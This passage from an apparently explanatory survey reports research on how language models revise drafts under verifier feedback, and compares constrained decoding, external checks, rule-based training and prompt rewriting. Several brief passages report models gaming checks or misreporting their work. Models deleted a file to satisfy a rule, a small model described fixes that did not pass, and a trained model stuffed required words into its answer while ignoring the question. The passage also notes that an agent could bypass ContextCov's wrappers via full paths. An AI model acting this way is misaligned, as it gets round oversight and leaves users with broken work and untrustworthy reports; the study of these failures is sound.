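The result depended almost entirely on which model revised the draft. Llama led by between 42.5 and 77.1 points, and leaving out drafts that already complied hardly changed its lead. Llama scored somewhat higher on the other models' drafts than on its own, but those differences could be due to chance.

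### Requested changes and actual changes

For a length rule, researchers can measure how a model responds to feedback by comparing the change in word count that the verifier requests with the change the model makes. Let $d_t$ be the number of words by which draft *t* exceeds its target, and let $a_t$ be the change in word count at the next revision. Then

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t$$

and an exact correction has $a_t = -d_t$. Suppose the 93-word ticket summary must have exactly 80 words, so the verifier asks for 13 fewer. A model that removes 13 words is finished. If it removes 6, the summary has 87 words and the next report asks for 7 fewer. If it swaps some words for others without changing the total, it is no closer. If it removes 30, the summary has 63 words and the error has grown from 13 to 17.

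A model that always makes a fraction *g* of the requested change multiplies its error by 1 − *g* each time:

$$d_t = (1-g)^t \, d_0$$

If *g* is one half, four revisions reduce a 13-word error to less than one word. If *g* is above 2, the model overshoots so far that every revision makes the error larger. Real models don't apply a constant fraction, and many respond differently to large and small requests.

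Jiang and colleagues measured these responses for ten models. For each text, they varied only the target, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. A model's response curve is its median change in length for each request. The researchers drew the curves from 24 texts and checked them on 48 others, and the two sets agreed closely for every model.

Some models barely responded to requests for small changes in length. The median change by Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero for every request from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. Such a model may bring a draft near its target and then fail to make the last small correction. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when asked to shorten a text and to add too little when asked to lengthen it.

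Gemma 2 9B's median changes were close to the requested ones, yet it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The median can be accurate even when individual edits miss by a word or two, which is enough to fail an exact-length task.

The curves also predict edits less accurately than their consistency suggests. On separate revision runs, a model's own curve predicted its edits with an average error of 15.54 words, compared with 17.45 for one curve shared by all the models. But for six of the nine models in this comparison, predicting no change in length was more accurate than the model's own curve.

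### What training and size change

The table compares two base models, trained only to predict text, with their instruct versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. It gives the share of edits on the 48 test texts that fall in each column. The columns overlap because an edit can go in the right direction and still overshoot.

| Model | Right direction | Larger error than before | No change in word count |
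|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruct | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Further training made both models less likely to increase the error. Llama also learned to edit in the right direction, whereas Qwen more often left the length unchanged.

The Llama base model failed to use information it already had. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a draft was too long or too short, and it was right 90.1% of the time for the base model and 88.0% for the instruct version. This is not surprising, since the feedback report itself gives the direction of the error.

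The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B completed 79.0% of exact-length tasks in the chat format it was trained on, but only 47.7% in plain text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model in the wrong format could mistake the lower completion rate for an inability to revise.

Within the Qwen3 family, final success on exact-length tasks rose steadily with model size, from 1.5% for the 1.7B model to 30.0% for the 32B model. Size predicted success poorly across families, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4% with a quarter of Qwen3 32B's parameters.

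### Failed runs usually repeat themselves

Most runs that never succeeded contained the same draft, character for character, at least twice. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs.

| How the failed run ended | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical drafts in a row | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
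| A cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Some other repetition | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| No draft repeated | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |

In the ticket example, the model might return the same 84-word summary three times, each time after feedback that it is four words too long.

Adding randomness alone evidently did not fix this. The models on the researchers' own machines had always chosen the most probable next token, which may have encouraged loops by leaving no random variation to break them. When the researchers reran 60 tasks with random sampling, Llama's average success rate rose from 83.3% to 83.9% and Gemma's from 36.7% to 38.9%, while Qwen3 14B's fell from 18.3% to 13.3%.

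Failing runs that repeat themselves are less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues estimated the odds that exact-length runs still failing after the fourth revision would succeed in the remaining four. After adjusting for the current error, the model and several other factors, the odds for a run made up entirely of repeats were 0.047 times those for a run with none. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of success, one made up entirely of repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 to 0.130, and it does not establish that repetition causes failure, because a task that is too hard for a model could cause both.

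### Clearing the conversation

The earlier drafts in the conversation could make a model keep repeating itself, much as contrary answers pulled models away from an instruction in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest report.

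In the main comparison on exact-length tasks, clearing the conversation made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. The edits also went in the right direction more often. Yet final success rose only from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. The researchers had selected runs in which Llama's drafts were too long and GLM's too short, so the gains might differ in other runs.

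Tests on lexical and compositional tasks gave less consistent results. Across nine combinations of model and task, clearing the conversation changed the chance of a new draft by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. This is partly because, when a model returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision, clearing the conversation recreates the prompt that has just failed. In 199 of 209 such cases, the model wrote the same text again. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the combinations, and the ninth had only 11 cases.

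Replacing the full record of earlier attempts with a summary can also lower the success rate. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Seq@K*, which tested 16 models on tasks with feedback after each failed attempt.

### Twenty-four more rounds

Eight revisions might be too few for models that improve slowly but steadily, so Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs, 24 from each of six models, up to revision 32. Only 12 succeeded. 113 were still failing after revision 32, and 19 filled the model's context, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

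Ten of the 12 successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had still been improving at the eighth revision. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B had one each, and GLM-4 9B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B had none. More rounds are worthwhile for a model whose error is still shrinking, but not for one that keeps returning the same text.

### A similar plateau on questions with known answers

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a comparable limit on reasoning and knowledge questions. When a model answered incorrectly, it received feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The researchers masked the final answer in the feedback. The model could try up to ten times.

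The experiments covered three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level. The shortfall on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 3% to 8%.

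To find out why errors remained, the researchers had o4-mini classify the questions that the two Claude versions left unsolved in four of the question sets. It labeled 62.8% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude did not use it properly. People agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word, because a model can identify where its proof went wrong and still be unable to complete the proof. In a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, which looks more like inability than resistance. A model also wrote the feedback, which was sometimes wrong, so the experiment does not separate the reviser's failures from errors in the feedback as cleanly as a test with a verifier does.

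However, models often kept choosing the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions after learning that those options were wrong, which resembles the repeated drafts. The researchers also tried generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed. This helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target, so preventing repetition, like clearing the conversation, was not enough to produce the right answer.

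### Feedback on several written requirements

In *Ask, Fail, Repeat*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested revision on prompts closer to the ticket example. Their benchmark, Meeseeks, has more than 700 Chinese prompts with several requirements each. After a failed answer, they tell the model which requirements it missed and why, and it answers again, for three attempts in total. Code and language-model judges check the answers together, with a reported accuracy of 98.4%.

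The last column shows the share of non-compliant first answers that the models had fixed by the third attempt, after subtracting any compliant answers that they made non-compliant.

| Model | First attempt | Second | Third | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 47% |
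| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6% | 48.5% | 54.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 18% |

The paper's text describes gains of more than 50 percentage points for most models, but its results show gains of 13 to 30 points. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and even the best failed to satisfy more than a fifth of the prompts after two rounds of feedback.

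Feedback reduced the advantage of thinking mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's joint rate was 12.3 points higher with thinking on at the first attempt and 3.6 points higher at the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the conversation replaces some of the reasoning that a reasoning model would otherwise do on its own.

By the third attempt, the models had been told about each failure but still met only 48.9% to 81.3% of the word-count requirements. They met only 44.4% to 66.7% of the language requirements, such as mixing Chinese and English in equal parts.

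These repair rates are far below those of GPT-5.6 Sol. They are also below Claude Opus 4.6's 65% correction rate in CCTU, which is measured per violation rather than per answer. The guided scores in *RefineBench* are higher too, at near-perfect, but the feedback there could reveal part of the answer.

### Newer models

Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that recent models use specific feedback well. In one, Yen and colleagues used AdvancedIF, a set of complex instructions, to compare five independent attempts with five successive attempts in which the model got feedback on each attempt before making the next. The gap between the best and worst of seven models was 33.3 points with independent attempts and 6.7 points with feedback. Claude Sonnet moved from last place to a tie for first. There were only 30 tasks, so 6.7 points is about two tasks.

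Feedback can also widen the gap between models. On HumanEval Pro, a programming test, the gap among four models grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 in the same comparison. Scores also spread out in the exact-length results, where all 19 models began between 0.2% and 7.3% and finished between 1.5% and 99.6%. A model's first-attempt score can therefore be a bad guide to how well it revises.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested three Claude models on 25 proposed code changes containing 31 deliberate violations of project rules. An outside checker reported where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, and the model had up to two passes. A run counted as a success only if the model fixed every violation and the code still compiled and kept its feature.

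| Model | Reviewing alone | With the checker's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Many of the rules were not visible in the code, so a model working alone often could not know them. The comparison therefore measures the value of learning both the rule and the violation. Wynter also works for the company that sells the checker, although a separate program scored the results. The rates with reports are still good evidence that the two larger models can make a specific repair.

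### How specific the report has to be

Correct feedback can be too vague to help. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, but 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns when the feedback included a case that its answer got wrong. It solved 7 when given only an error message and 8 when simply asked to correct itself.

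User feedback often describes the consequence of a broken rule without stating the rule. Someone at the ticket company might complain that the dashboard cuts off a summary but not mention the 80-word limit. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested agents with such feedback. The leading models fixed 37.0% to 58.7% of the reported requirements by their next submission. About 40% were still unmet after two submissions, although the same models met 84% of those when they had the full specification. Most often, they fixed the consequence the user had described but left the underlying rule unsatisfied.

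Simple, precise requests produced much better results in *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants. The messages named a missing field, specified the format of the revision and told the assistant to take the value from a source. When the assistants responded in time, they succeeded in 91 of 99 cases of one type and 109 of 126 of another. Adding a missing ticket number is a repair of this kind, and most current models would probably manage it on the first attempt.

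### Does repairing one constraint break another?

Suppose a model repairs a reported violation with probability *r*, and independently breaks each of *m* other constraints with probability *b*. The chance that the new draft satisfies everything is

$$r(1-b)^m$$

If the ticket model fixes the length 90% of the time but has a 5% chance of breaking each of the other five rules, only 70% of its revisions will comply.

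*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system that writes a story scene by scene, checks each scene for contradictions and prompts the model to repair them. Each story had a minimum length of 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. When the system reported many errors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but left the story too short. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated corrections made the models focus on the checker at the expense of length.

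This is weak evidence. Li and colleagues show that the conflict can occur, but they describe it only in a short discussion and do not count how often it happened. They used only 20 story prompts, and they leave out GPT-5's results for the two longer targets because the system did not work reliably there. The checks for contradictions could also be wrong, so the feedback was not exact. Three other models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged above the minimum at all three lengths with the same system.

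In *Logical AI OS* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters was given a list of its errors and the target values, and told to change only those items. In 9 of 27 answers, it broke items that had previously passed. In 13 answers, it returned a report of its changes without the answer itself. Of the 25 items it described as fixed, 7 passed. The sample is tiny and the model is small, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

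Wynter's test used more runs and newer models. Given the checker's reports, Haiku 4.5 removed every violation and kept the added files in 107 of 125 runs, but in 21 of those the code no longer compiled or had lost its feature. The same happened in 5 of 118 runs for Sonnet 5.5 and 9 of 125 for Fable 5.1. The models had no tools to compile the code, so they could not catch these errors by running it.

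The models could also satisfy a rule by deleting the file that broke it. The checker normally warns the model if a newly added file disappears. With that warning off, Haiku removed the feature in 19 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. With it on, the counts were 7, 2 and 0. Without the warning, removing the feature broke no rule that the checker reported on, so a report can be exact about the listed constraints and still leave out something the user needs.

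Competing constraints can also cause loops in which satisfying one constraint violates another, as *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime* (Eshghie, 2025) describes. Tasks that require words at fixed positions risk this because inserting one word near the start moves every later word by one place. Yen and colleagues likewise found that a revision can address all the feedback and still fail because it breaks a requirement the previous attempt met.

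In the exact-length tasks, however, getting stuck was a bigger problem than undoing earlier progress. Among the seven models that Jiang and colleagues accessed through outside providers, only five of 3,359 runs reached the exact word count and later lost it. Few runs could have lost it, because a run ended as soon as it had both the exact word count and the required phrases. But 90.2% of these models' 650 failed runs also ended as close to the target length as they had ever been.

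## What reduces violations better than asking for a revision?

A request for revision still relies on the model to meet the constraint, and many models fail to fix violations even when given exact feedback. Sampling five answers or instructing a model to plan also helped less than expected, or not at all. The alternatives below restrict what the model can write, check its output externally, retrain it or change its instructions.

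| Where the method acts | What it can guarantee | What it only makes likelier | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | Format, permitted values, banned strings | Correct content | Extra computation for each token |
| Around the model | Access rules, order of steps, resource limits, and that no output leaves the system after failing a check | A finished output that complies | Writing the checks, extra model calls, some tasks with no output |
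| In training | Nothing | All kinds, mainly those that resemble the training rules | A training run, possible losses elsewhere |
| In the prompt | Nothing | All kinds | Model calls while testing the wording |

### Removing invalid tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding limits each token to those that can still lead to valid output. The developer supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules for how the text may be put together, or a schema, which lists the fields and data types of a JSON object. Suppose the ticket company's schema requires a whole number called `ticket` and a text called `summary`, as in this object:

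`{"ticket": 4817, "summary": "The refund has not arrived."}`

The process repeats four steps until the object is complete:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A program uses the schema and the text so far to find the tokens that could continue a valid object.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
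4. The system picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

After `{"ticket": `, the model might assign a probability of 60% to the digit 4, 25% to a quotation mark, 10% to a hash sign and 5% to the digit 1. A whole number can't start with a quotation mark or a hash sign, so the program removes both. The probability of the 4 rises to 60/65, or 92%, and that of the 1 rises to 8%. This prevents `"4817"` and `#4817`, but the model can still write 1817, which is the wrong ticket.

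The same method can restrict a field to a fixed list, keep a number within a range or exclude a banned word. It could also enforce the 80-word limit, but only by forcing the text to end there, possibly mid-sentence. The guarantee of valid JSON fails if the model runs out of tokens before it writes the closing bracket.

### Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

Most of the accuracy loss from structured output seems to come from the request for a format. In *The Format Tax* (2026), models answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structured format. Enforcing the format with a grammar raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 55.7%. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) summarises the same work as finding little or no accuracy loss for most proprietary models. For the others, letting the model reason first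 and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that removing tokens cannot by itself lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the decoder must permit the correct answer $Y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to that answer (0.65 at the step in the ticket example). Then

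$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1.

Their experiments, on open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, fit the proof. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names, and Qwen3 32B then extracted the answer from that model's reasoning. Restricting the extracted answer to exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when Qwen3 1.7B did the reasoning, and from 86.8% to 89.9% when Qwen3.5 9B did.

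The proof doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside the JSON object, because the format can change the reasoning. Four of six models scored 13 to 21 points lower on the letters task when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely first. Qwen3 8B scored 6 points higher. Part of the advantage of free reasoning may come from Qwen3 32B, which wrote the final answers after the models reasoned freely.

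Enforcing a schema can make very small models much less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with less than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. Enforcement raised the share of valid objects from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in unusable JSON.

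Ray also asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

If enforcement was the only difference, the calendar result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because there were no invalid entries to prevent. The decoder may have imposed something stricter than the schema, such as a fixed field order or spacing style, or the prompts may have differed. Results can also vary by model. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports gains for weaker models, but Hermes 4 405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. A developer should compare answers with and without enforcement on the actual model and software.

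### Valid form, wrong content

Current models often produce valid JSON without enforcement, so wrong values are the larger problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from 5,000 text records. The median model followed the schema 97.5% of the time, but even the most accurate, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of the individual values right. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time but returned a completely correct object only 48.6% of the time.

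The scoring is strict, so a model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit for that value. Singh and colleagues also work for a company whose model appears in the ranking, though it did not come first. Neither point changes the conclusion that a schema check misses most of the errors.

Singh and colleagues also tested the schema enforcement that model providers offer on 115 meeting transcripts. Schema compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Because all three models still broke the schema in some cases, a company should still run its own schema check. A limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut off some of the longer objects.

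Constrained decoding adds some computation at every token, and more for complicated grammars. Using a second model call for formatting nearly doubles token use, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint only to the final answer added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

### Letting ordinary software enforce the rule

A model can only request a tool call, and other software carries it out. As in CCTU, that software can block any call that breaks an access, order or resource constraint, so the ticket company can use it to enforce all three of its tool rules.

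Code can also produce parts of the written answer. The company already knows the ticket number, so its software can insert the number and build the JSON object around a plain-text summary. The model then has to satisfy only one of the six rules in the example, the 80-word limit.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applied the idea to coding agents. Developers often list a project's rules in a file such as `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads but may not follow. ContextCov uses language models to turn each rule into a check. Some checks block forbidden commands before they run. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or find files and dependencies in the wrong place. If a rule depends on the code's purpose, a model judge gives a warning instead.

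The test covered 300 programming tasks from 12 projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. One version of the agent had only the instruction file. A second also received comments from Claude Opus 4.5, and a third received reports from ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback lasted at most five rounds.

| Agent | Final code with no reported violation | Tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
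| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| With comments from a model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| With ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The checks removed all the violations involving commands and project structure. The remaining ones were in the code itself, where ContextCov reports violations but leaves the agent to fix them. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with the checks in place.

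The 88.3% partly measures how well the agent satisfied ContextCov's own checks, because the same checks gave the feedback and the score. The checks also made mistakes. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code, they judged 82.8% to be real. An agent can therefore lose time on a rule that nobody wrote, or change good code to satisfy it.

The 50.3% is more doubtful. Sharma reports that ContextCov's checks found 151 clean results and an average of 1.01 violations for the agent with model comments, but the paper gives the same two figures for Claude's review of that agent's code. Both figures are unlikely to match by chance, so the 50.3% may come from Claude's review instead of ContextCov's checks. In Claude's review, only about 30% of the results from each of the other two agents were clean. The comparison between 67.0% and 88.3% is not affected, but the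 claim that model comments increased violations needs confirmation.

Strict checks also block some legitimate actions. ContextCov applies the strictest reading of an ambiguous rule, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. ContextCov is also not a security barrier, because it places wrapper scripts where the system normally looks for a command, and an agent could bypass them by calling the original program by its full path. Sharma designed it for agents that make mistakes, whereas access controls need protection that the agent cannot get around.

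### Accepting only edits that help

For most written constraints, the model still has to produce suitable text. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) leave the writing to the model but use code to select which edits to keep. Their system adapts reading passages to one of five difficulty levels, each a range of US school grades. A passage's grade is the mean of its scores on four standard readability formulas.

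Code scores the passage. If the score is outside the range, the code prompts the model to replace words, change sentences or both, depending on what is causing the error. It then scores the edited text and keeps the edit only if enough of the original content remains and the score is in the range or closer to its centre. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries another kind. The process stops after five rounds. An ordinary revision, by contrast, can replace a better draft with a worse one.

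The content check compares the names, numbers and main keywords in the two versions:

$$\text{fidelity} = 0.45\,R_{\text{names}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{numbers}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{keywords}}$$

Each *R* is the share that the edited text keeps, and the total must be at least 0.72 (0.85 for some edits). A text that loses half its names but keeps all its numbers and keywords scores 0.775, so it can pass. A text that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" can also pass.

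| Model | One request, no difficulty feedback | With the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not tested | 95.0% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the loop's effect, because the single requests started from a topic and the loop started from an existing passage. There were also only 38 single requests per model. But the two models tested both ways improved by more than 60 points, which is too much to dismiss.

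The system also scores success with the same formula that it edits towards. That is a fair test if the constraint is the formula's score, just as a word count is a fair test of a word limit, but not if the company wants text that people find easier to read. Zhou and colleagues did not ask readers whether the passages were easier. The method used about 8,800 to 19,600 tokens per accepted passage, which is a lot for a few hundred words.

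Consistent errors are easier to correct in advance. Pilot tests showed that models wrote too little, especially at the easiest level, so the system's prompt sets a target of 420 words there to get 300. The ticket company could do the reverse and set a target of 65 words, while its verifier still enforces the real limit of 80.

### When no compliant output arrives

A check that rejects every violation ensures compliance only among the outputs that pass. In the readability test, 11 of 240 passages never reached the target. At that failure rate, the ticket company would have no summary for about 460 of 10,000 tickets.

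The system needs a planned response to these cases, and the last draft should not go out as if it had passed. For the ticket company, a sensible order would be:

1. Fix in code whatever code can fix safely, such as a missing ticket number.
2. Stop early if the model returns the same draft twice, and try a fresh draft or another model.
3. After a fixed number of attempts, mark the ticket as failed and send it to an employee with the best draft and the list of remaining violations.

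The schema should let the model indicate that it can't fill a field. If the schema requires a refund amount and the customer never mentioned one, constrained decoding forces the model to write a number anyway. Allowing a value such as `null`, or adding a field for the reason, lets the model leave the amount blank.

The right response also depends on how much harm a violation would do. An 84-word summary may be more useful than none, and the company could deliver it with a warning if its database accepts the extra words. An unauthorized read should stay blocked no matter how many attempts have failed.

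### Training on rules that code can check

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For explicit constraints, the program can score an answer by checking whether it meets them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), who introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models this way on the 25 constraint types in IFEval and 29 new ones. None of these 54 types appears in IFBench. Ye and colleagues trained models on 7,906 MulDimIF prompts and rewarded each answer for the number of constraints it met.

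| Model | Test with the same constraint types as the training | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 3 8B | IFEval: 81.1% → 92.2% | IFBench: 25.5% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval: 74.7% → 89.1% | IFBench: 31.3% → 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MulDimIF: 36.2% → 88.1% | IFEval: 70.8% → 79.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | MulDimIF: 56.2% → 86.9% | IFEval: 82.4% → 86.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking on | MulDimIF: 64.4% → 85.8% | IFEval: 86.9% → 86.9% |

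These gains are large compared with those from unaided revision, and the trained model needs no extra calls. Training even helped with length, usually the weakest category. Llama 3.1 8B met 49.6% of MulDimIF's length constraints before training and 93.4% afterwards. On prompts with constraints from all four categories, its score rose from 12% to 84%.

However, much of the improvement applies only to the rules in the training set. The trained TÜLU model scored above 90% on familiar constraint types but failed most IFBench prompts. Qwen3 14B gained 21 points on MulDimIF but did not improve on IFEval, though it had less room to improve there.

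Models can also overfit to the numbers in a rule. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits outside the test's ranges, such as 20 to 40 sentences, it did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own ranges. A model trained on wider ranges that included the test's values did as well as the latter or better. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also helped, even though the test prompts had at most three. A company that trains its own model should therefore vary both the limits and the combinations of constraints.

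Ye and colleagues looked inside the trained models to explain the gains. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, which control how much each earlier token influences the next. In several examples, tokens that stated a constraint, such as "5 words", had more influence on the answer after training. Ye and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the models to recognize constraints.

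The explanation is plausible, but the size of a change doesn't prove that the change caused the improvement. A stronger test would be to copy only the changed attention modules into the original model and measure how much of the improvement remained.

### Better compliance, worse answers

A model rewarded only for following checkable rules may neglect the task. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asks how a flower shop should set its prices and also requires certain words, bold text and a minimum length. The trained model repeats the required words in bold and never addresses the pricing question.

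The training also lowered TÜLU's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second reward. An answer that satisfied the verifier gained a point if a model trained on human preferences rated it highly, and lost half a point if not. This kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6 but lost most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for training on the verifier alone.

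General performance held up better in the MulDimIF experiments, though not everywhere. Qwen3 8B with thinking off gained 7.7 points on a knowledge test but lost 10.1 points on a programming test, equivalent to about 26 of its 257 problems. One of the paper's examples of success also contains a new error. When asked how to pronounce "Gaza", the trained model capitalises its answer as required but gives a pronunciation that begins with a "z".

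### Training with a judge as well

Code can't check many requirements, so these need a judge, but training rewards can combine the two. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model with rewards from code checks and a model judge, and the model scored 84.5% on IFEval. The score was 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the judge.

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, trained Qwen3 4B on 1,000 examples, using a language model as the judge. The examples accompany ComplexConstraints, the company's benchmark of 75 workplace prompts with many interdependent requirements, such as a restaurant schedule that must respect staff availability and religious restrictions. On prompts held back from training, the model met 73.4% of the individual requirements, up from 57.9%. Qwen3 235B, which is about 60 times larger, met almost the same share.

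The rate at which the model met every requirement also rose on two other tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. This suggests that the training carries over to other prompts. But Surge has a commercial interest in showing that such data works, and its comparisons cover only instruction following and conversation, so they would miss any losses in areas such as coding. Training against a judge can also teach a model to write what that judge scores highly.

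### Rewriting the constraints in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest option for a company that can't train the model. Purpura, Wang and colleagues tested an automatic way to do this on 500 prompts in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (January 2026). A model writes three answers, and a judge scores how well they meet each constraint from 0 to 10. Another model then chooses whether to rephrase a constraint, split it, merge several or change their order. The cycle repeats up to five times, and the system keeps the wording with the highest score.

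| Prompt | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B | Average score, Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| With a list of constraints | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| After rewriting the list | about 96% | about 97% |

Adding the list made the biggest difference, but the researchers had created it from the judge's scoring questions. As with the checklists in *RefineBench*, the models had in effect seen what the judge would look for. Listing constraints that were already clear in the prompt would probably help less.

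The gain of about five points from rewriting may also be too high. The system tried several versions, sampled answers at random and kept the highest-scoring version, so some versions probably won by chance. The edits did not seem to depend much on the detailed scores. When the researchers withheld them, the share of prompts that improved fell only from 41.1% to 38.1% for Mixtral and from 35.2% to 34.4% for Llama.

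The method depends on the judge, which agreed with two people 81% and 79% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 96% of the time. A rewrite can therefore raise the judge's score without improving compliance. The repeated calls, many of them to a model with 70 billion parameters, would also be too slow and expensive to make for every request.

The ticket company could avoid most of these problems because it uses the same six rules for every ticket. It could rewrite the prompt once, score the versions with its verifier instead of a judge, and then test the best-scoring version on tickets it hadn't used to choose it.
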